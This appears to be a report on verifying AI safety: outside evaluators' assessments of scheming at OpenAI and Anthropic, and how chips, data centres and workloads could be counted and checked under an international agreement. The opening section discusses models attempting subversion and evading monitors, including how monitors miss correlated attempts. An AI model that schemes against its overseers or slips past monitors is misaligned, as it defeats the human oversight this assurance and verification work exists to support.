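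Apollo can test the claim that **training did not incentivise subversion**, which here means scheming, by looking through training data and rewards for cases in which the model gained by deceiving its overseers. One such case would count against the claim, and a pattern of them would refute it. Finding none would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a model can learn bad behaviour from rewards that look harmless.

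**Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.** Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. This claim is the closest to traditional testing, and evaluation awareness weakens both. Access to unreleased checkpoints lets Apollo check whether an earlier version misbehaved and when it stopped.

**Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Apollo can examine monitoring records and the behaviour they flagged, but rare attempts are hard to rule out across a large number of tasks. Suppose agents have completed a million internal tasks, and assessors read 3,000 at random without finding an attempt. If they would always recognise one, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 task in 1,000 contains an attempt, which still leaves room for hundreds among the million. Searching the tasks that the monitor flagged would be more likely to find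 attempts, but only if the monitor works.

**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** The evidence for the previous claim depends heavily on this one. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and its misses are independent, the chance that five attempts all escape is about 1 in 3,000. If its misses share a single cause, so that either every attempt escapes or none does, the chance is 20% however many attempts the model makes. The weakness at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of actions is a reason to take the 20% figure seriously. Assessors can test the claim by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitor finds, though planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

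If any one of the four claims fails, OpenAI can tell roughly what to repair, which it couldn't do from a single grade for the whole model. The claims cover only scheming, so a model could satisfy all four and still help a customer build a weapon or do damage by mistake.

### The autumn agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development and promised to admit embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The agreements that followed vary widely.

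| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
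| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess the four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

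OpenAI's fourth partner is Transluce, a research group. OpenAI has said the first assessments all concern alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use.

METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Its six staff there have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' design). Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will try to share details when the stakes justify it (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing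 what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest level. The middle level offers more information than the lowest and publication rights similar to METR's. At the lowest level, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Accenture's work, led by its AI business, Faculty, is at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

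OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Boise State Public Radio reported that many researchers thought they fell far short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Von Arx noted that none of the four groups could read employees' Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz suspects that this framing is a way of retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, but he also thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and useful questions without being forced to.

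Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can ask OpenAI to approve more. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means.

The rule about formal confirmation helps guard against employees' mistakes and gossip, but it also lets a company keep an accurate statement out of a report because it is awkward. Apollo can limit the damage by telling readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explaining how this affects its conclusions. As with managed access in biology, a refusal does not prove that anything is wrong.

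### Three dismissals

The rules on talking to employees matter more because OpenAI had confirmed six weeks earlier, on 1 October, that it had dismissed three people who worked on AI safety. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the company called this a "significant breach of trust". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. The company denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" in any way, but gave no details of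 what the three had done.

The former employees believe that OpenAI used the information rules as a pretext for firing them. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and he thinks he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any trade secrets. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to a letter the three published, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

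Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing the same secrets or breaching its former employees' privacy, or it may have none that would persuade a neutral reader. The employees know what OpenAI told them, but not necessarily everything its investigators found. After the dismissals, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups in November. This is some evidence against the fear that it would use the dismissals to cut METR off, but it doesn't show why the three employees lost their jobs.

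The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. An engineer who believes this will give an evaluator short answers and volunteer nothing. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, including that its safety researchers keep up an open dialogue with outside ones.

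A company needs to be able to discipline people who leak, but written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company and its staff better than relying on a manager's impression of how much someone talks. In October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Whether they do so may depend on how the company treats the first employee whose remarks embarrass it.

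### How independent are the evaluators?

METR admits that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this influenced the design of its spring report as well as smaller decisions. An evaluator that annoys a company can lose its access. Fear of bad publicity deters a company from expelling an evaluator only if the public would find out, so letting companies leave silently, as METR did in the spring, removes most of the deterrent. A guaranteed right to publish helps more, because the evaluator does not have to win an argument about every paragraph. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over publication during the negotiations, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

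Besides disliking criticism, the companies want control because they worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. At Anthropic, METR keeps the embedded team separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects.

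Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a separate problem. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that they wanted a ban on evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with those companies, or whose payment depends on what they find. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so Accenture seems to have the kind of other business ties that the letter wanted to rule out.

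Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the work is urgent and somebody has to pay for it now, but it agrees that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one client, which is less true of a small evaluator that depends on a few contracts. But a consultancy that helps sell a company's products has a reason to want those products to look safe, even if no single fee depends on it.

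Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company can learn a lot from a contractor who finds faults in its training, but this relationship is a reason not to treat Goodfire's findings as an independent check on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

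METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, and its donors include individuals, charities and public bodies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey suggests it is willing to contradict the company in public, but one critical review cannot rule out a subtler sympathy for the company.

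Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid because few people can do this work. Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Korbak at the British government's AI Safety Institute when they helped write the 2024 paper on safety cases. Both later joined OpenAI. A ban on evaluators with friends or former colleagues at AI companies would exclude many of the people with the relevant expertise. Apollo has a narrower rule that bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation.

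The small number of evaluators also limits what they can read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security services, so it has an interest in more auditing, but the volume of material supports his point. At one message a minute, six people working eight-hour days would need about 24 working days to read the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident alone. Evaluators therefore have to rely on samples and on software, which may itself be an AI model with blind spots.

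### Evidence that readers cannot see

Evaluators may see enough evidence to convince themselves but be unable to share enough to convince others. After the test of OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to reveal where it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell from a short summary whether the findings were minor or serious.

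The autumn agreements improve on this by letting METR (at Anthropic) and Apollo (at OpenAI) explain how redactions affect their conclusions. An evaluator can also compare the full and redacted versions of a company's own report, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Readers still have to trust the evaluator's assurance that the missing passages would not change the verdict, but that assurance is easier to accept from an evaluator than from the company that removed the passages.

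*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the auditors are, what they examined, what methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. This would let readers see, for example, that an evaluator spoke only to employees the company had picked, though they still could not check the secret evidence. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

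If a second evaluator had access to the same evidence, readers could compare the two sets of findings, which would be more useful than a description. METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's training, so their reports may overlap enough for this. If Apollo started work when OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months of work will end in mid-March 2027.

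## Can AI chips and data centres be counted?

Embedded evaluators can examine only the companies that admit them. A government that suspects a rival state of secretly training a forbidden model has no evaluators there, so most proposals for international AI rules start with chips, which outsiders might be able to count.

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. Sales are traceable because the chips are expensive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of measurement, cost about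 $500,000 in 2025. Large numbers of chips also need a conspicuous supply of electricity. The main complication is China's growing domestic chip industry, whose records are outside the reach of American regulators.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. They concede that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty. Its specific limits still make it possible to test how well chip counting would work.

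### Keeping the ledger

Chip accounting relies on a material balance, as nuclear accounting does:

chips made = chips in declared data centres + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed + chips missing

Under the draft treaty, monitors would track each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of its chip clusters, listing their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would still be counted until somebody certified their destruction, because someone might otherwise repair and resell them.

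Inspectors would then check the register against the chips in each building. Scher and Thiergart note that states could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Chips are easier to count than Iraq's growth medium was, because each is a separate object with its own number. Inspectors could also check a random sample instead of opening every server. If 1% of the 100,000 chips listed at a site were missing or fake, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the sampling formula given earlier.

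A count is accurate only for the day inspectors make it. Seals on the server racks and cameras over the exits help inspectors detect whether chips were moved between visits. Inspectors use the same tools at nuclear plants. Serial numbers also make it harder for an owner to show inspectors the same chips at two sites.

The ledger would have to be extremely accurate. If factories had made a million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 10,000 would be missing. If each of those performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, together they could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. Most of the missing chips might be in a warehouse that was late filing its records, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

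### Locating a chip by signal delay

Remote checks could reduce the number of visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a guide for American policymakers, describes a method that uses features advanced chips already have. Each chip holds a cryptographic key that identifies it. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Manufacturers would have to update the chips' built-in software, and somebody would have to set up landmark servers near the main data centre hubs.

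Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, a reply that takes t milliseconds gives

greatest possible distance = 100 km × t

A reply after 5 milliseconds means that the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server. The real distance is usually shorter, sometimes much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Even a fast network cannot make a distant chip look much closer than it is. Operators can estimate the chip's location by combining its distances from several servers at known locations, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

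According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the location estimate is typically very imprecise, although it can be much more precise if a landmark is close to the chip. How much this imprecision matters depends on where the chip is supposed to be. Southern Malaysia is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a reply from Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds to reach a Malaysian landmark. Even a crude measurement could tell the two places apart. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time.

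Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the chip's key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could falsify the chip's location. The method also fails when a chip is switched off. Avellar, a co-author of the policymakers' guide, acknowledges that the method reveals little about chips during shipping and storage. A chip that doesn't reply may be in a crate, broken or in the wrong country, so somebody has to follow up. A video tour of the data centre costs less than a visit, but the host could stage it or use AI to fake the footage. Avellar suggests using delay measurements as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

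### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a system of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The software collects data such as temperature, power use and network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, the chip signs the data with a certificate installed during manufacture, and Nvidia's servers verify the signature. Officials can then compare the chip's location with the site named on its export licence.

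At first, customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring software. For that reason, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. The software also cannot switch a chip off. Nvidia wanted to avoid suspicion that it had built in a secret means of control, a concern China's cybersecurity regulator had already raised, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports.

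Nvidia has since made the system harder to refuse. It first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, it extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing ("neoclouds"). It also promised physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), but that Nvidia has not announced any penalties for customers who don't comply.

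Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

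In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed sources as saying that the lawmakers reconciling the House and Senate versions had agreed by 4 December to keep it. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is harder to sustain now that Nvidia requires tracking of its own customers, although there seems to be no published independent test of Fleet Intelligence's accuracy.

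The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would have to enforce the law. Avellar says the agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully meet its needs. Accrediting private auditors could add capacity, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### How many chips are already missing?

Criminal cases give some idea of how many chips American regulators have lost track of. The Senate Banking Committee cites smuggling cases that the Justice Department announced in November 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. In one, prosecutors described an attempt to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China. In March, they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. Senator Mike Rounds' office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese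 networks with deals above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The charges may not all lead to convictions, and the figures may overlap.

At about $31,000 per H100, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips and $1 billion about 32,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they cite no source. Buying 100,000 would cost about $3 billion, which is plausible given the charges, but 1 million would cost about $31 billion, far more than the public cases seem to support. Even the lower estimate is about as many chips as Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers.

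Trade records reveal only a small part of this. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors, or about 430 chips at the H100 price, moving along Southeast Asian trade routes. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation there and in the United States. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a large purchase does not show that anyone diverted the chips.

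Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed had deployed. In early December, CafeF reported that he had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, though not necessarily through Megaspeed. Nvidia's count may well be correct, but the company profits from the sales, so another government would have reason to want an independent count.

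### Finding an undeclared data centre

Missing chips have to run somewhere to be useful, so one way to look for them is to look for the data centres that house them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs, grouped by whose cooperation they need.

| Method | Cooperation needed | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
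|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | None | Large buildings and cooling equipment | Small or concealed sites |
| Whistleblowers | None | Secret sites and training runs | Staff may be unable to make contact |
| Energy monitoring | None | Unexplained power use | Other industries use as much |
| Customs data | None | A surge in chip imports | Chips made at home |
| Financial intelligence | None | Large hardware purchases | Hidden ownership |
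| Data centre inspections | The host state's | The size of a site and its chips | Covers only sites inspectors know about |
| Chip factory inspections | The host state's | How many chips a factory makes | Covers only known factories |
| AI developer inspections | The host state's | Code, training records and staff accounts | Records may be incomplete |
| Chip location tracking | Chip makers' | Where chips are | Older chips may lack it |
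| Reporting by the chip | Chip makers' | Forbidden uses | Needs more development |

Most of the evidence for the methods that need no cooperation comes from other fields. The IAEA uses satellite images to plan inspections, and independent analysts have used commercial ones to spot new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. In finance, three whistleblowers helped American regulators win a $415 million settlement from Merrill Lynch, and one bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to a bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. American officials check some arms exports before and after shipment. These precedents show that the methods can uncover illicit activity, but Wasil and colleagues do not estimate how often the methods would uncover a hidden data centre.

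Satellites are most likely to detect large sites. Scher and colleagues say that a site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. Electricity data can then help analysts estimate how many chips the site holds. An H100 draws 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling double that to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site that draws 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. But if the chips were a newer model that did twice as many calculations per watt, an analyst who assumed they were H100s would underestimate the site's computing capacity by half. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants can use as much power, so the draft suggests that inspectors visit smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

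Insiders may be the best source on smaller sites, because a technician knows what a building contains even if it looks ordinary from above. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every cluster size from 100,000 chips down to 16. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. A state running a secret project could still stop its staff from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy, but these need the state's consent.

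### One large site or a hundred small ones

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP is five times the threshold in the American state laws. The time it takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

With 100,000 H100s, each performing 4×10^14 operations a second, the run takes about 145 days and draws roughly 140 megawatts. Satellites would probably reveal a site of that size. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller clusters and shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered them.

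| H100s in the cluster | Power draw | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kW | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | Year 2 |

If the owner split the 100,000 chips equally among 100 sites, each site would hold 1,000 chips and draw about 1.4 megawatts, an amount a hospital might also use. Scher and colleagues think sites of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

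But spreading out the chips also creates more opportunities for discovery. Suppose each of the 100 sites has a 5% chance of being exposed in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is exposed is then more than 99%. If each site's chance is only 1%, that chance is still 63%. The sites would probably not be fully independent, since good secrecy would protect all of them. However, inspectors who found one site could look for the rest through its suppliers and staff.

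The draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips looks reasonable if each cluster works alone. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume the chips use a faster, less precise number format and run at 50% of their maximum speed. Either would be a long time to keep a project secret. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in 18 days, or about a week on their assumptions. They accept this gap because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

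The draft's timetable is harder to defend. Article V gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100s, but according to an appendix, finding the clusters of 16 to 100 chips should take two years. A government acting in good faith could therefore be in breach for most of the treaty's first two years. Before the search ended, a cluster of nearly 100 chips could finish a forbidden run, which would take under ten months at the speed assumed here or about four months at the speed assumed in the draft. Later deadlines for smaller clusters would keep such governments in compliance but would not prevent these runs.

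### Distributed training, better algorithms and old chips

Developers may be able to combine small clusters through distributed training, in which computers at several sites train one model together over a network. If 100 unmonitored clusters of 16 chips could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. At half efficiency, they would need 36 days. The draft forbids owners to network small clusters for this purpose and bans research on distributed methods that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, but these bans don't help inspectors detect violations.

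Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. A covert project needs roughly as many chips spread across a hundred buildings as in one, or more if distance makes training less efficient, and it must obtain all of them. This argument is convincing for chips that inspectors have followed since the factory, but less so for chips that smugglers moved before the counting began.

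More efficient algorithms are a bigger threat to chip counting, because they reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a 27-fold fall, 16 chips could do in about 67 days what now takes them five years. The 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips after two years to provide the same protection. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

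Their answer is to restrict the research as well. The treaty's technical body could also tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce the ban. That may be feasible, but a researcher can develop an idea without making any recorded purchase. The treaty would then depend on monitoring people and their work, which is less reliable and more intrusive than counting chips.

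Chips already sold are a problem even though new ones may soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A software update could add location tracking to some older chips, but their owners could decline to install it.

A hidden stock of AI chips could become more dangerous even as it wears out, because better algorithms would make the surviving chips more useful. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia, so a hidden stock would gradually wear out if inspectors tracked all new production. But if half the hidden chips failed over three years while algorithms improved at the historical rate, the rest could do about 13 times as much as the whole original stock could at the start. The stock would become less dangerous only if algorithmic progress slowed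 sharply. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start locating clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before any treaty takes effect.

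## Can inspectors tell what AI chips are computing?

A government that has located every large cluster still does not know what the chips are computing. The same 100,000 H100s could be used to answer customers' questions, design drugs or train a model that a treaty forbids. Workload verification means checking what a party computes on its AI chips. It would be fairly easy if inspectors could read everything on the machines, but an inspector from a rival state could then copy a trained model. The party that runs the chips, called the Prover, therefore has to show that it follows the rule without handing over its model, data or code.

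### Four claims and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that a Verifier has to check: the Prover ran the computations it declared, those computations follow the rule, the declared data centres did nothing else, and no large undeclared data centres exist. Inspectors count chips to check the fourth claim. A violator will lie about whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors had a 90% chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible violator would hide a site, and the system would offer little more than 20% protection.

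Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers". Each is a set of similar methods that could in principle check all four claims by itself. They limit this to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the Verifier must trust | Readiness | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, data and results inside the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Basic versions on sale | Flaws in the chip that nobody can repair |
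| Network recorders | Data passing between machines | Whoever builds and guards the recorders | Designs | Too much data, and no complete method of analysing it |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, heat and timing | Whoever builds and guards the sensors | Incomplete methods | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | The employees | Could start soon | A small, loyal team |
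| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | The interviewers' judgement | Could start soon | Employees who lie well |
| National intelligence | Communications, computers and informants | The intelligence agency | Already in use | Other states cannot check the findings |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, a violator would escape all six once in 64 attempts on average. But whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work depend on someone on the project revealing something. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the violator would escape once in 16 attempts. The technical layers are worth developing mainly because a state may be able to find a team that keeps quiet.

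### Security features inside the chip

Some of the technology is already on sale. When a recent NVIDIA data centre chip starts up, it first runs a small program that nobody can alter, which checks the next piece of software before letting it run. This process is called secure boot. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the chip then creates a signing key by combining a secret installed at the factory with measurements of its software. An outside computer can therefore check both that the chip is genuine, as in the location checks, and that it is running approved software.

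Confidential computing, a related feature, protects data while the chip processes it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, it protects the model, the prompts and the answers, including as they move between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Cloud customers use it to hide their data from the company that owns the machines. In verification, the Prover could supply an encrypted model and the Verifier an encrypted set of tests. The chip would run only a program that both had read beforehand, and would sign the result. Britain's AI Security Institute tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

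For inspectors to verify everything a data centre does, the chips' software would also have to issue a signed certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. The software would need a counter that the owner could not reset, because the owner might otherwise discard the certificate for a forbidden job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that protected memory on the chip could record the kind of computation the chip had performed. So far, developers have produced only a limited version of such certificates.

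All this assumes that the manufacturer is honest. A cloud customer can reasonably trust NVIDIA, but a Chinese inspector might not, and an American inspector would have similar doubts about Huawei. The security record is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these protections, and cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' protections. Software updates can fix some flaws but not those in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues think that without a major effort, on-chip checks will probably have permanent flaws that a determined state could exploit.

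### Recording network traffic

Rival states could jointly design simple monitoring devices and attach them to chips that are already installed. One such device, a network recorder, copies the data passing between machines. Recording each chip's own connections would reveal the most, but these carry about a terabyte a second and use proprietary technology that engineers would have to redesign. Connections between servers carry about a tenth as much, but a recorder there would still fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, so it would probably have to keep a random sample. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

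*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes putting the recorder at the edge of the data centre, with all traffic in and out passing through a gateway. Harack and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar boundary, which they called a digital perimeter.

1. The gateway overwrites technical details of each message that could carry a hidden signal, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
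2. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the message from it.
3. It sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the original messages.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover must then produce the matching messages in a protected facility, where software checks them against the declared work without showing them to the Verifier.

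The two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. This matters because a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes leave. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

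Nobody had built the gateway when its designers published their proposal in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. They note that other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, and they estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. These are reasonable grounds for building a prototype, which would still have to be tested to show whether the design works at full speed.

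Even a perfect gateway would detect only results that leave through it. A state could run a forbidden model entirely inside the building, or get the results out another way. The design therefore needs physical monitoring of the site, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

### Limiting the links between chips

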